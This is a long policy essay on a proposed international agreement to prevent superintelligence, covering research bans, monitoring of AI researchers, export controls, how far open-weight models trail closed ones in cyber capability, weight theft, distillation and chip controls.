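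When the United States ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights in 1992, it attached a reservation to the article requiring a ban on war propaganda, refusing to be bound where the ban would restrict constitutionally protected speech. It would probably attach a similar reservation to an AI treaty, and China might then ask why its own researchers should accept a stricter rule.

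The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights limits what the countries that have ratified it can ban. Article 19 protects the freedom to share information and ideas across borders. Governments can restrict this freedom by law where necessary for purposes such as national security or public health. A narrow ban on a dangerous method might therefore qualify, but vague categories such as the MIRI draft's would be harder to justify. The International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights also requires states to respect the freedom needed for scientific research. The United States has ratified only the first covenant and China only the second, although each has signed both.

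### What AI shares with the earlier cases

Several conditions made nuclear secrecy easier to maintain. At first, few people understood the research, and after 1942 most of the Americans who did worked for the government or its contractors. Weapons also required materials that only a large industrial program could produce. The other two fields lacked most of these conditions, and AI has some of them.

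| Field | People able to use the information | What else they needed | Who employed the researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Few at first | Uranium or plutonium, and the plants to produce it | Mostly governments and their contractors |
| Encryption | Any competent programmer | An ordinary computer | Universities and companies; some worked alone |
| Airborne H5N1 | Trained virologists | Virus samples or synthetic genes, and a laboratory | Mostly universities and public institutes |
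| Frontier AI | Thousands or tens of thousands of researchers | Large numbers of chips for training, far fewer to run a model | Mostly private companies |

Released weights most resemble encryption software, because the file is the working product. The volunteers who scanned PGP had a program they could run, while someone who read Morland's article still had no bomb. The comparison is less exact for the largest models, which need many chips, but a smaller model can run on a laptop.

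A paper on training methods is closer to nuclear research, since readers need computing power to make much use of it. Mark and Scher compare chips to fissile material and algorithmic advances to nuclear science. The comparison works best for methods that only help in very large training runs, which inspectors could monitor. It becomes less accurate over time because researchers keep reducing the computing power needed to reach a given level of AI capability, while physics sets a minimum amount of plutonium for a bomb.

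AI companies can keep research secret in some of the ways a state employer can, because they have commercial reasons to protect their methods and can require staff to sign confidentiality agreements. But they also hire each other's researchers, and their aim is to beat rivals rather than to prevent a weapon, as a government's would be. They would keep their methods secret without a treaty, and a treaty might weaken that secrecy if inspectors from rival countries had to read the code.

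Even a government agency whose staff keep its secrets cannot stop outsiders from making the same discovery. In the early 1970s, mathematicians at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, worked out public-key cryptography, which lets people communicate securely without first sharing a secret key. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, two researchers in California, published the idea in 1976, and GCHQ did not disclose its own work until 1997. Many more people are working on the same problems in AI today, so others may rediscover a secret method even sooner.

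## Controls on AI researchers

Researchers take their know-how with them when they change jobs, so a company could learn a great deal from new hires without seeing their former employer's files. Nearly 70 specialists left Seed, ByteDance's foundation-model unit, over the past year, according to *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026). About 30 of them joined Tencent, where one now heads the multimodal team.

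The book's treaty and the MIRI draft would both keep track of researchers. The book's treaty would monitor their whereabouts, but neither proposes to stop them from traveling. China already restricts travel by some AI staff, and the United States restricts what foreigners can learn at work.

### How many people there are to watch

Scher and colleagues base their figure of thousands or tens of thousands of capable researchers on estimates of several groups:

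| Group | Estimated size |
|---|---|
| People critical to frontier AI development | Hundreds |
| Technical staff at top AI companies | 5,000 |
| Attendees of top AI conferences | 70,000 |
| Employees of the main AI hardware companies | 1 million |
| People with basic technical knowledge of AI | Millions or tens of millions |

The figure of 5,000 combines the 2,708 contributors listed for six leading models with an allowance for companies such as Anthropic and xAI that do not publish enough detail. The size of the smallest group is partly a matter of opinion. David Luan, then head of Amazon's AGI lab, said in 2025 that there were fewer than 150 people he would trust to develop a frontier model with a huge computing budget.

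Intelligence agencies could probably keep track of 5,000 people, most of whom work for a few well-known companies. Tracking 70,000 would be much harder. The most worrying person might be in neither group, since work on a new algorithm may take only a few people. AI systems that do research would further reduce the number of people a secret project needs.

### How the checks would work

Article IX of the MIRI draft would require each country to make a domestic agency responsible for the research ban. The agency would stay in contact with researchers working near the restricted topics, explain the rules to them and penalize violations. It would also run a secure system for reporting and containing accidental discoveries.

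The Research Controls division would check that countries were enforcing the ban. American and Chinese officials could interview people who had worked on restricted topics or now worked in neighboring fields. The division could monitor whether and where these people worked. The two governments could also place auditors inside high-risk organizations, such as former AI labs.

A researcher's own government could supervise the interviews to prevent misconduct. This might protect the researcher from a hostile interviewer, but revealing a secret government project would then be dangerous. United Nations weapons inspectors had this problem in Iraq. They had the right to hold private interviews, but their chief, Hans Blix, reported in January 2003 that the 11 people they had asked in Baghdad would speak only at the government's monitoring office or with an Iraqi official present.

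Whistleblowers could avoid supervised interviews by reporting in secret. Article X of the MIRI draft would protect anyone who reported a suspected violation in good faith, along with their family and close associates. Confidentiality agreements could not be enforced against them. Countries would have to offer asylum and arrange safe travel. Scher and colleagues cite a 1992 American law that offered up to 750 visas to scientists from the former Soviet Union and the Baltic states. They suggest that countries could also pay whistleblowers, but warn that this may look like paying citizens to defect.

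The article seems to contradict itself on secrecy. It would allow the technical body to disclose a whistleblower's identity only when strictly necessary, but would also require it to give the United States and China all the information it receives, unfiltered. If the sharing rule took precedence, China could learn the identity of an engineer who reported a secret Chinese project. Negotiators would need to explicitly exempt whistleblowers' identities from that rule.

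Governments would also gather their own intelligence, for example from satellites and intercepted communications. They would promise not to obstruct each other's efforts, and the United States and China would each judge compliance independently. Scher and colleagues expect a determined intelligence service to notice a large secret project but are less confident that it would notice a small one.

### What a researcher would have to do

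The agreement would bind governments, so researchers' legal duties would come from the national laws that implement it. Under the MIRI draft, an engineer who improves training methods at a leading AI company would have to stop any work in the banned category and could not teach it, publish it or supervise others doing it. The national agency would expect the engineer to report any banned method discovered by accident during other work.

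American or Chinese officials might ask a monitored engineer for interviews, and they would have a record of the engineer's job changes. The MIRI draft does not specify whether the engineer could refuse an interview or have a lawyer present. It sets no end date for monitoring, so someone who left the field might still be monitored decades later. Researchers could ask the Research Controls division to change what counts as restricted, but Article IX gives them no way to appeal against being monitored.

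Each country would set its own penalties, which would have to be proportionate and severe enough to deter people. Scher and colleagues point to the fines and prison terms in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. They also suggest that countries explore treating a deliberate attempt to build ASI as a crime against humanity.

### Chinese travel limits

Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026) reported on May 26 that top AI staff at private Chinese companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, need official approval before they travel abroad. The article relied on anonymous sources, and Reuters said in *China Restricts Overseas Travel for Top AI Talent at Alibaba and DeepSeek* (2026) that it could not immediately verify the report. The restrictions reportedly affect startup founders and executives as well as researchers, but the number of people they cover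 is not public.

China has since created a clearer legal basis for such limits. Rules that took effect on September 15 let officials stop citizens from leaving the country if they have broken export-control or technology-trade rules in ways that may endanger industrial or technological security. According to Reuters' *China imposes new travel restrictions on citizens and foreigners* (2026), people who return after committing illegal acts abroad that harm national security can also face exit bans of six months to three years. The proposed AI export catalogue, once final, will probably give officials more grounds for exit bans, because sharing a listed technology without a license would violate export rules.

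According to the Taiwanese news site Newtalk, Bloomberg reported on September 28 that the limits now extend to the spouses and children of some AI and semiconductor executives, who need approval even for short trips. It is unclear whether the rule applies to the families of everyone under restriction. The government reportedly plans to restrict more people over time.

Requiring permission to travel may prevent a foreign company from hiring a senior engineer, and keeping the engineer's family at home gives the engineer a strong reason to return. But engineers can still explain a method in a video call, and these limits don't affect moves between Chinese companies. The limits may also drive away younger people. According to Newtalk's account of a Bloomberg analysis, some engineers may have to choose early in their careers between sensitive work in China and a life abroad.

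### The American deemed export rule

The United States mostly lets researchers travel but controls what some of them can learn. Under its export regulations, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country, known as a deemed export. Boston College's *Key Definitions* lists demonstrations, oral briefings and site visits among the ways this can happen, so it doesn't require a shipment or file transfer.

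A company needs a license to share technology with a foreigner in the United States if it would need one to send the same technology to that person's home country. For example, if a company needs a license to send a chip design to China, it generally also needs one to show the design to a Chinese engineer in California. Permanent US residents, refugees, and people with asylum are exempt. *Deemed Export FAQs*, an old but still useful guide from the Commerce Department's export bureau (BIS), explains that the rule does not prohibit hiring foreigners. It justifies the rule by saying there is "no more effective way" to disclose know-how than working side by side.

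The Commerce Department classifies a person by their most recent citizenship or permanent residency. An Indian citizen who becomes a permanent resident of Britain counts as British, even while working in the United States. The State Department applies stricter rules to military technology and counts every country where the person has held citizenship.

The deemed export rule has little effect on most university AI research because the usual exemptions for published information and fundamental research apply. It also covers only technologies the government has chosen to control. Because the Trump administration abandoned the control on model weights in 2025, deemed exports probably matter more for chip design than for methods of training AI.

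However, the government can extend its control quickly. Its June 2026 order against Anthropic also covered the company's foreign employees (Xinhua, *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models*, 2026). For 18 days, Anthropic could not legally let them use Fable 5 or Mythos 5 without a license.

The US and Chinese governments both designed their controls to protect a national lead. A Chinese researcher who stays in China can keep improving frontier models, as can an American in California. An agreement to prevent ASI would have to restrict that work wherever it happened.

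### Paying weapons scientists to stay

When the Soviet Union collapsed, thousands of its weapons scientists lost much of their income, and Western governments worried that countries such as Iran or North Korea would hire them. The United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia agreed in 1992 to set up the International Science and Technology Center (ISTC), which opened in Moscow in 1994. A similar center opened in Kyiv in 1995. The centers paid scientists to do civilian research, often with foreign partners. By its own count, the ISTC has supported more than 70,000 scientists.

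Scher and colleagues cite the ISTC as a precedent for monitoring researchers' employment and for offering incentives as well as penalties. Participation in the ISTC was voluntary, and its grants gave foreign officials a reason to visit institutes and learn who worked there.

Evaluations of this approach were mixed. In 2005, Deborah Ball and Theodore Gerber published a survey of 602 Russian physicists, chemists and biologists. About 20 percent said they would consider working in North Korea, Iran, Syria or Iraq, but scientists with Western grants were significantly less likely to say so. This is encouraging, though the survey measured what scientists said they might do, and those who won grants may already have differed from the others.

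Auditors at the US Government Accountability Office found in 2001 that the State Department lacked complete information on how many senior weapons scientists there were and where they worked. It also had no access to those at important institutes under the Russian defense ministry. In 2007, the auditors examined a similar Energy Department program and found that more than half of the scientists paid through 97 projects had never claimed any experience with weapons of mass destruction. Russia left the ISTC in 2015, and the center moved to Kazakhstan.

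AI researchers would cost far more per person. Paying 5,000 of them $500,000 each would cost $2.5 billion a year. *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* puts the top of the Chinese market at 20 million yuan, or $2.8 million. Paying all 5,000 that much would cost about $14 billion. Governments could afford either amount, and salaries would probably fall once the most lucrative work became illegal. The program would have to concentrate on people with dangerous skills, which earlier programs often failed to do.

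### The Khan network

A single employee can take sensitive technology to another country, as the Pakistani metallurgist Abdul Qadeer Khan did. In 1972, he joined a Dutch company that worked for Urenco, a European uranium enrichment consortium. He saw designs for its centrifuges, which enrich uranium, and helped translate technical documents. In December 1975, he left for Pakistan with copied designs and the names of suppliers, and later led Pakistan's enrichment program.

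From the 1980s, Khan and his associates sold centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya. The network collapsed after the United States and its allies intercepted a shipment to Libya in October 2003, and Khan confessed on Pakistani television in February 2004.

A rule like the deemed export rule might have stopped Khan from seeing the designs. But Swiss and German engineers were also important to the network, and a nationality check would not have flagged them at a European company. Closer attention to Khan's behavior might have worked better. The Dutch authorities were already suspicious of him in 1975, and former prime minister Ruud Lubbers later said that they held off arresting him at the CIA's request.

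Customers of A. Q. Khan's nuclear smuggling network needed more than know-how. Libya bought centrifuge parts and a bomb design but never built a working enrichment plant. Pakistan succeeded with a large state program and years of imported equipment. If frontier AI continues to need large clusters of chips, a researcher who defects will be most dangerous in a country that already has those clusters.

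### The right to leave and other objections

Article 12 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights gives everyone the right to leave any country, including their own, with a national security exception like the one for free speech. The UN committee that interprets the covenant said in 1999 that a government may not keep people in the country merely because they know state secrets. The covenant does not fully bind China, which has not ratified it.

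The European Court of Human Rights reached a similar conclusion in Bartik v. Russia (2006). Russia had refused a passport to a former rocket engineer who wanted to visit his sick father in Germany. The court found a violation, partly because he could have passed on secrets without leaving Russia. An AI researcher could also pass on secrets over the internet without travelling.

The interviews and employment checks in the MIRI draft are less intrusive than exit bans, which would also undermine the draft's own whistleblower system. The draft forbids governments to restrict whistleblowers' movement in retaliation, and its offer of asylum is of little use to someone who cannot leave the country. An agreement should probably prohibit exit bans based only on a person's expertise.

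Controls based on nationality can also backfire. In 1950, the United States stopped the rocket scientist Qian Xuesen from returning to China, partly because of what he knew. Officials suspected him of being a communist and kept him from sensitive work. They let him go in 1955, and he became a founder of China's missile program. The Justice Department's China Initiative, which ran from 2018 to 2022, frightened many scientists of Chinese descent. A survey of about 1,300 such scientists, published in 2023, found that roughly six in ten had thought about leaving the United States.

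The MIRI draft avoids some of this by banning certain kinds of work, regardless of who does them. Its enforcement is less equal, since only American and Chinese officials would conduct the interviews. A researcher in India or France might reasonably object to being questioned by two foreign powers. Drawing interviewers from more countries would be fairer, but more governments would then learn sensitive details.

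Countries whose researchers train abroad could lose an important source of expertise, as well as access to publications and model weights. The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026) reports that for every 30 Chinese researchers working on AI in the United States in 2025, only one had moved the other way. It also reports that the Trump administration has made hiring foreign researchers harder. In *The new frontier in the US-China AI race* (2026), Li, an analyst at the Singapore research institute RSIS, warns that tacit knowledge stops spreading under such restrictions. Famous researchers may still find ways to move between countries, but students and mid-career engineers have fewer connections.

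A narrow agreement would not affect most study abroad. A doctoral student from Kenya could still go to Canada to learn to build medical or agricultural models, or study general machine learning as long as the course did not teach banned methods. However, universities that feared penalties might reject foreign applicants. Governments could reduce this risk by publishing a list of subjects that need no clearance and promising not to punish universities for teaching them.

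## How much spread an agreement could prevent

Governments might place limits on weights, papers and researchers to stop AI capability from spreading, to delay its spread, or to keep only the most dangerous capabilities out of reach. People who disagree about whether such limits would work often have different aims in mind.

Stopping spread is the hardest goal to achieve, and no clause could achieve it for models that are already public. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared models on an index of general capability and found that on December 3 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that a closed model first reached 93 days earlier. Anyone can therefore download a model roughly as capable as those the leading companies were selling at the start of September. A clause can stop spread only if it takes effect before a model's weights are public.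 A cap on training prevents the spread of models above the cap if every developer obeys it, and a release ban prevents the spread of a single model if nobody leaks or steals its weights.

An agreement could delay spread more easily than prevent it. Limits on publishing research and checks on researchers would mostly cause delay, since other people eventually find the same methods. A delay helps only if people use it. A few months might be enough to repair many software flaws before attackers get a tool that finds them, but probably not to prepare a country for new biological weapons.

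An agreement with the third aim would leave most models free to download. The tiered release plan from the Centre for Future Generations works this way. The MIRI draft is similar in that it would allow every existing model and is meant to prevent ASI. Either approach has to take effect while the dangerous capability exists only in closed models or doesn't exist yet.

### How far open models trail closed ones

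In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that leading open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by four to seven months in cyber capability. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, testers gave each model 70 short tasks in areas such as cryptography and finding software flaws. The easiest suited someone with a technical background but little security experience, and the hardest required an expert with at least ten years of it. Each model had five attempts at every task. The testers then matched each open model to an earlier closed model with a similar score and counted the months between their release dates.

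GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.AI released in June, did about as well on these tasks as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. The seven-month figure comes from The Last Ones, a simulated corporate network in which a model must carry out a 32-step attack by itself. AISI estimates the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which is nearly seven months older. AISI gives this result less weight because it has only a few such simulations. AISI also cannot tell whether a model that stalls lacks the cyber skill for the next step or the ability to keep a long task going. The simulations also lack the active defenders that a well-protected network would have.

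AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025, so open models have been catching up. They are also cheaper to run. One attempt at the network cost about $85 with either Opus model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which did not get as far. The open models' safeguards barely interfered with the tests.

AISI says the gap gives defenders time to prepare, because they can use the best closed models before attackers have anything similar without safeguards. It warns that its estimate may not hold for the large jump in cyber ability that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April.

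A later test suggests that the gap is wider for the most dangerous skills. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), examined Kimi K3 shortly before Moonshot published its weights. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 scored 32 percent on a test of exploiting 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's engine, and GLM-5.2 scored 24 percent. But K3 never achieved the most serious result, running code of the attacker's choice, which the best closed models did for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

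On the simulated network, K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, but it finished the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that K3 can attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once someone has given it access. That ability is now permanently available to the public, but as of July only closed models could reliably exploit the hardest flaws.

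Other estimates depend heavily on the test. Epoch AI found an average gap of four months in general capability in the first part of 2026. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* estimated a gap of six to seven months for the newer GLM-5.3. *How far behind are open models* compares 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten on private ones, perhaps because developers can tune their models to tests they have seen. All of these figures count from the day a closed model went on sale. Companies often have stronger unreleased models, so the true lag is probably longer.

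### Copies already in circulation

Just Security's *America Needs a New Theory of Technological Power* reports that Chinese models made up 41 percent of the past year's downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Developers have built more than 200,000 other models from Alibaba's Qwen family alone. Transformer found thousands of versions of advanced open-weight models with their safeguards deliberately removed, including hundreds based on OpenAI's gpt-oss. These are counts of files, many of which may have few users. But to withdraw a model, officials would also have to find all the models built from it.

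Only Miotti and Wasil's ban on possession and the MIRI draft's limit on further training would apply to these copies, and neither would take away what people can already do with them.

### Theft

Someone who steals a closed model's weights gets around every limit on release. In the best-known cases so far, people with legitimate access leaked the weights. LLaMA leaked this way in 2023, and in January 2024 an employee of an early customer of the French company Mistral leaked a Mistral model. Such cases are weak evidence of how well a leading company could resist a foreign intelligence service, and a successful theft might never become public.

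The Conditional AI Safety Treaty deals with theft most directly, because its audits would cover information security. The MIRI draft would prevent developers from creating new models above the cap, but it would also make existing models more valuable to thieves, because a stolen model that now falls behind within months would stay near the frontier for years if training stopped worldwide. The draft's technical body could also demand copies of models trained under its monitoring, which would give thieves another place to steal them from. The draft requires this body to have "robust security practices" but doesn't specify them.

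### Distillation from hosted models

Keeping a model's weights secret does not prevent distillation, and Anthropic has accused four Chinese developers, including Moonshot, of distilling Claude on a large scale. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a report from the Washington think tank SCSP, uses Anthropic's own counts to put the total at more than 44.8 million exchanges through about 49,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic attributes over 28.8 million of these exchanges to operators linked to Alibaba, within about six weeks in spring 2026, but only about 150,000 to DeepSeek.

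It is less clear how much the outputs helped. SCSP acknowledges that Chinese companies have made real engineering advances and that benchmark scores cannot separate these from the effects of distillation. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that when American officials accused Moonshot of building K3 through distillation, other researchers pointed to the lack of evidence and to the model's technical innovations. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation might explain K3's poor results on the hardest cyber tasks. Nobody has shown this, but it is plausible because a rival can copy few dangerous answers from a hosted model that refuses dangerous requests.

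Better evidence comes from Z.AI, which missed the planned November release of its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, after American companies tightened their defenses. One person familiar with the matter told reporters that increasingly effective safeguards against distillation were part of the reason, according to *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026). If this is right, distillation was saving Z.AI months of work, though it may not have been essential.

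No article in the MIRI draft deals with distillation directly. Inspectors would see the training data for any run above 10²² FLOP, so they might notice a large set of another model's answers, but they would not see the data for smaller runs. A training cap would also limit the damage, because distillation mainly helps a developer catch up. If the leading models stopped improving, distillation could bring others up to their level but probably not far beyond it.

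### Developers outside the agreement

Countries outside the agreement could go on training and publishing models. Few could match the leading companies, but a country no longer has to be a superpower to train a model above the MIRI cap. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) mentions a public consortium in Switzerland that trained a national model on public supercomputers and released its weights, data and code. The model, Apertus, has 70 billion parameters and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb of 6 FLOP per parameter per token, its training took 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about six times the cap.

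The MIRI draft deals with non-parties mainly by denying them AI chips. Past smuggling gives some idea of how well that might work. Scher and colleagues think that between 100,000 and a million H100s had probably reached China by 2025 despite American export controls. A smaller country might find smuggling harder, since China is a huge market and its government strongly wants chips.

The research ban would not bind people outside the agreement, so they could also rediscover a banned method, or invent a better one, and publish it. The list of approved methods would keep developers inside the agreement from using the discovery in large monitored runs, but anyone could read about it. Z.AI's latest model illustrates how much a new method can help. The company released GLM-5.4 on November 23, when it was already short of computing power. It built the model on an existing one with 750 billion parameters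 and says a new design lets the model match others three or four times that size, The Business Times reports.

### A timeline

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If China stopped as well but nobody enforced the limits elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. These are rough figures from 2025, and six months may now be too long, given how close Kimi K3.1 Pro is to the leading US models.

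To see what the estimates mean for spread, suppose that an American company is 12 months away from a closed model with some dangerous capability, that open-weight models keep trailing closed ones by four to seven months, and that an agreement takes effect today.

| Who stops | First model with the capability | When anyone could download it |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Month 12, closed, in the United States | Months 16 to 19 |
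| United States | About month 18, in China | About month 18, if the developer publishes it |
| United States and China | About month 36, in a third country | About month 36, if the developer publishes it |
| Nearly every country | Between year 4 and year 15, in a hidden project | Possibly never |

If the United States stopped alone, the capability would arrive six months later, but the public could still download it at about the same time. China's leading developers usually publish their weights, so defenders would lose the months in which only closed models had the capability. The result would be better if Chinese companies slowed down without American models to learn from, or if China kept the model closed.

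An American ban on open release that still allowed training would achieve even less. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, is about three months behind Kimi K3.1 Pro by Raschka's measure, so the strongest open-weight model would still be available to download. Just Security argues that such a ban would move the world's developers to Chinese models. According to Mozilla, Washington debated a ban in the summer and decided against it.

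If China and the United States both joined, the delay would be long enough to matter, because two years might give governments time to bring in other countries or strengthen their defenses. The third country would start with the Chinese and American weights that were already public, which could shorten the delay, but a shortage of chips could lengthen it.

Scher and colleagues give no figure for near-universal membership, so the last row is a separate calculation. The main danger would then be a secret project on chips that inspectors had missed. Suppose the capability takes 10²⁷ FLOP with today's methods. Sixteen H100s can perform about 5 × 10²³ FLOP in a year, so training would have to become 2,000 times more efficient before a one-year run was enough:

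10²⁷ ÷ (5 × 10²³) = 2,000

This would take about 6.9 years at a threefold improvement each year and about 3.3 years at a tenfold improvement. A hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s would need only a 32-fold gain, which would take 3.2 years at the slower rate or 1.5 years at the faster one. If research limits halved the logarithmic rate of progress, each wait would double. Adding the year of training gives a range of 2.5 to 8 years without research limits and 4 to 15 years with them.

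The calculation assumes that the hidden project learns every new method and that governments never lower their chip limits, so the real delay could be longer, but AI systems that do research could make it much shorter. In either case, the number of members and the research limits matter far more here than a rule about publishing weights.

### Seeing a violation in time

A public release is easy to detect, because the developer wants people to find it, but nobody can reverse it. A private transfer of weights to one foreign company or government may go unnoticed for years. If officials find out, they have some chance of recovering the few copies, though they could never be sure the recipient had not made more.

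The MIRI draft's procedures are too slow to contain a release. A country that receives a complaint has 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to explain itself. By then, mirror sites around the world would have the file. A waiting period before release would work better, and K3 shows that a short one could be useful. Moonshot announced the model on July 16. On July 23, UK AISI and CAISI released preliminary results, which found that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. Neither institute had any power to delay the release, and Moonshot published the weights on July 27.

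Secret training leaves more physical evidence. The table shows how easily Scher and colleagues think governments could find a cluster, and how long the cluster would need for training. The researchers assume the chips run at low precision and half their maximum speed.

| Cluster size (H100s) | Chance of finding it | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Very good | 3 hours | 4 months |
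| 10,000 | Good | 1 day | 3 years |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 12 days | 32 years |
| 100 | Poor | 4 months | 320 years |

Clusters small enough to hide are therefore too slow to train a frontier model with today's methods, although they could break the 10²⁴ cap fairly quickly. A country with large declared data centers, by contrast, could throw out the inspectors and complete an illegal training run before sanctions had much effect. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this risk and accept it so that people can keep using existing AI.

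The agreement allows up to 20 surprise inspections a year in each country, with access within 24 hours, but the Executive Council has to approve each one by consensus. The United States and China both sit on the council, so either could apparently block an inspection of its own territory or a formal finding that it had broken the rules. The two countries would have to rely on their own intelligence services and on each other's threat to leave the agreement.

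### Measures against non-parties

The MIRI draft treats a country that stays outside as a possible source of ASI and sets out increasingly severe ways to prevent it:

- **Denying hardware.** Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips or the machines that make them to non-parties, and would need authorization to sell them other advanced chips. Non-parties could still rent AI chips in member countries under monitoring, although members could end this too.
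- **Economic and diplomatic pressure.** Members could restrict trade, freeze assets, deny visas, or ask the UN Security Council to act.
- **Disruption.** As a last resort, a member could sabotage a project with a cyberattack, seize its chips, or destroy its hardware by military force.

Before disrupting a project, a member would need credible evidence that someone was trying to build ASI or was about to try. As soon as security allowed, the member would have to publish its reasons and the conditions under which it would stop. Other members would agree not to retaliate. The Executive Council would review the action only after the damage was done.

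Denying hardware is the most promising of these measures. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the most advanced lithography machines needed to produce them. American controls are weaker today because China is building its own supply chain. If China joined the agreement, non-parties could not turn to Chinese suppliers either.

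Sanctions have a poorer record. They did not stop North Korea from building nuclear weapons after it left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, as Scher and colleagues point out. Military force has delayed nuclear programs, and a data center is at least as easy to hit as a uranium plant. But an attack could start a war over a project whose purpose was uncertain. Scher and colleagues argue that threatening an attack openly makes it less likely that one will be needed.

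None of these measures would undo a release that a non-party had already made.

### What release limits add to chip controls

Chip controls already seem to be slowing open-weight models. Unnamed sources told The Business Times that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if the US rule of November 19 completely cuts off its access to computing power in foreign data centers. The same restrictions could delay GLM-5.5 into 2027.

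Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about two months behind when its weights came out. The gap grows until the next release, so Moonshot's newest model would be about five months behind on average with a release every six months, and about eight months behind with a release every year. These estimates assume that each new model still comes out only two months behind, which is optimistic for a company that has lost much of its computing power. The three extra months would be a useful delay and would not require any government to ban a release.

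If chip controls were strict enough to enforce a training cap everywhere, developers would have no new models above the cap to publish. A release limit would still matter for two groups of models.

New models below the cap will become more capable as methods improve, but existing closed models are the more urgent problem. Companies could keep them under the MIRI draft, including the ones that are well ahead of anything public. On the index Raschka uses, Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 368 points, and Kimi K3.1 Pro has 337. The draft would not stop a company from publishing one of these closed models the day after the agreement took effect. Doing so would give everyone capabilities that the training cap and chip controls could otherwise have kept closed for years.

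Publishing a model's weights would also weaken the measures against countries outside the agreement. A country without enough chips to train a leading model could download one from a member country and run it with far fewer chips than training requires. Chip controls mainly limit who can build a powerful model, so a release limit would add some control over who can use one.

An agreement with a training cap should therefore also forbid companies from publishing their existing closed models that exceed the cap. This would be easier to enforce than most of the draft's other rules, because fairly few companies hold the weights of these models, and those companies are known and still have a commercial reason to protect them.

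## The charge of technological exclusion

A country without a leading AI company can train its own models, pay for hosted access to foreign ones, or download open weights. Very few countries can afford to train a competitive model. A foreign company or government can cut off hosted access overnight, as happened in June 2026 when the United States ordered Anthropic to bar foreigners from its two best models. Nobody can withdraw weights that a country has already downloaded. An agreement that ended open release would therefore make every other country dependent on the states that wrote it.

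The MIRI draft would leave today's open-weight models in circulation, so the loss would come later. People who cannot afford the leading closed models, or do not trust their owners, can now wait a few months for an open model to catch up. Under the draft's cap, nobody could train an open equivalent of Claude Fable 5.2 unless methods improved enormously, which the research ban is meant to prevent. Anthropic could keep selling access to Fable 5.2 for as long as the cap lasted, possibly decades, so the lag of a few months could become close to permanent.

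The charge does overstate how much independence a country gains by downloading a model. Running the model still takes hardware, and Kimi K3 needs about 70 H100 chips at 16-bit precision. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) reports that many African projects to build national AI rely heavily on American cloud companies and grants. The United States could not delete these projects' copies of the weights, but it could make the models much harder to use.

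### How far the drafts invite the charge

Article I of the book's treaty would let only parties carry out AI activities that need international supervision. Only parties could own or operate AI chips or chip factories that might lead to ASI if unsupervised. The MIRI draft has nearly the same article, and Scher and colleagues write that non-parties lose this access "for the safety of the Parties and of all life on Earth".

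This rule excludes any country that does not join, rich or poor. Scher and colleagues want as many countries as possible to join, and suggest offering them security and access to AI infrastructure, and imposing sanctions if that fails. But a small country would have little choice, because it would lose its supply of AI chips if it refused.

Joining the MIRI agreement would not give a country a vote. The Executive Council, which would start with only the United States and China, would set policy, adopt the budget, approve surprise inspections and appoint the head of the technical body. Each council member could veto that body's decisions. The council could invite parties of its choosing to its debates. It could also admit new members, and Scher and colleagues expect governments to bargain over seats according to their power. They argue that a small council can change the rules quickly and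 that the United States and China would dominate any agreement anyway. The book's treaty is less open to this complaint because ten of its council's 15 members would be elected.

The two governments' power would reach into fairly ordinary projects. Suppose Kenya wanted to teach an existing model with 70 billion parameters better Swahili. By the usual rule of thumb, the training would cross the draft's monitoring threshold at about 24 billion tokens:

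10²² ÷ (6 × 7 × 10¹⁰) ≈ 2.4 × 10¹⁰ tokens

Kenya could train a model of 8 billion parameters on up to about 210 billion tokens without asking anyone. Beyond that, the run would need both American and Chinese approval, and at about 240 billion tokens it would be illegal. Kenya might never reach the lower limit, because there is probably not that much Swahili text online.

Countries that want to train a large model from scratch would lose more. Under the cap, a new model trained on as much text as Switzerland's Apertus could have only about 11 billion parameters, less than a sixth of Apertus's size.

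### The nuclear comparison

Scher and colleagues modeled their preamble on that of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in 1970 and has 191 parties. The NPT recognizes the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China as nuclear-weapon states because each had exploded a nuclear device before 1967. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and accept inspections.
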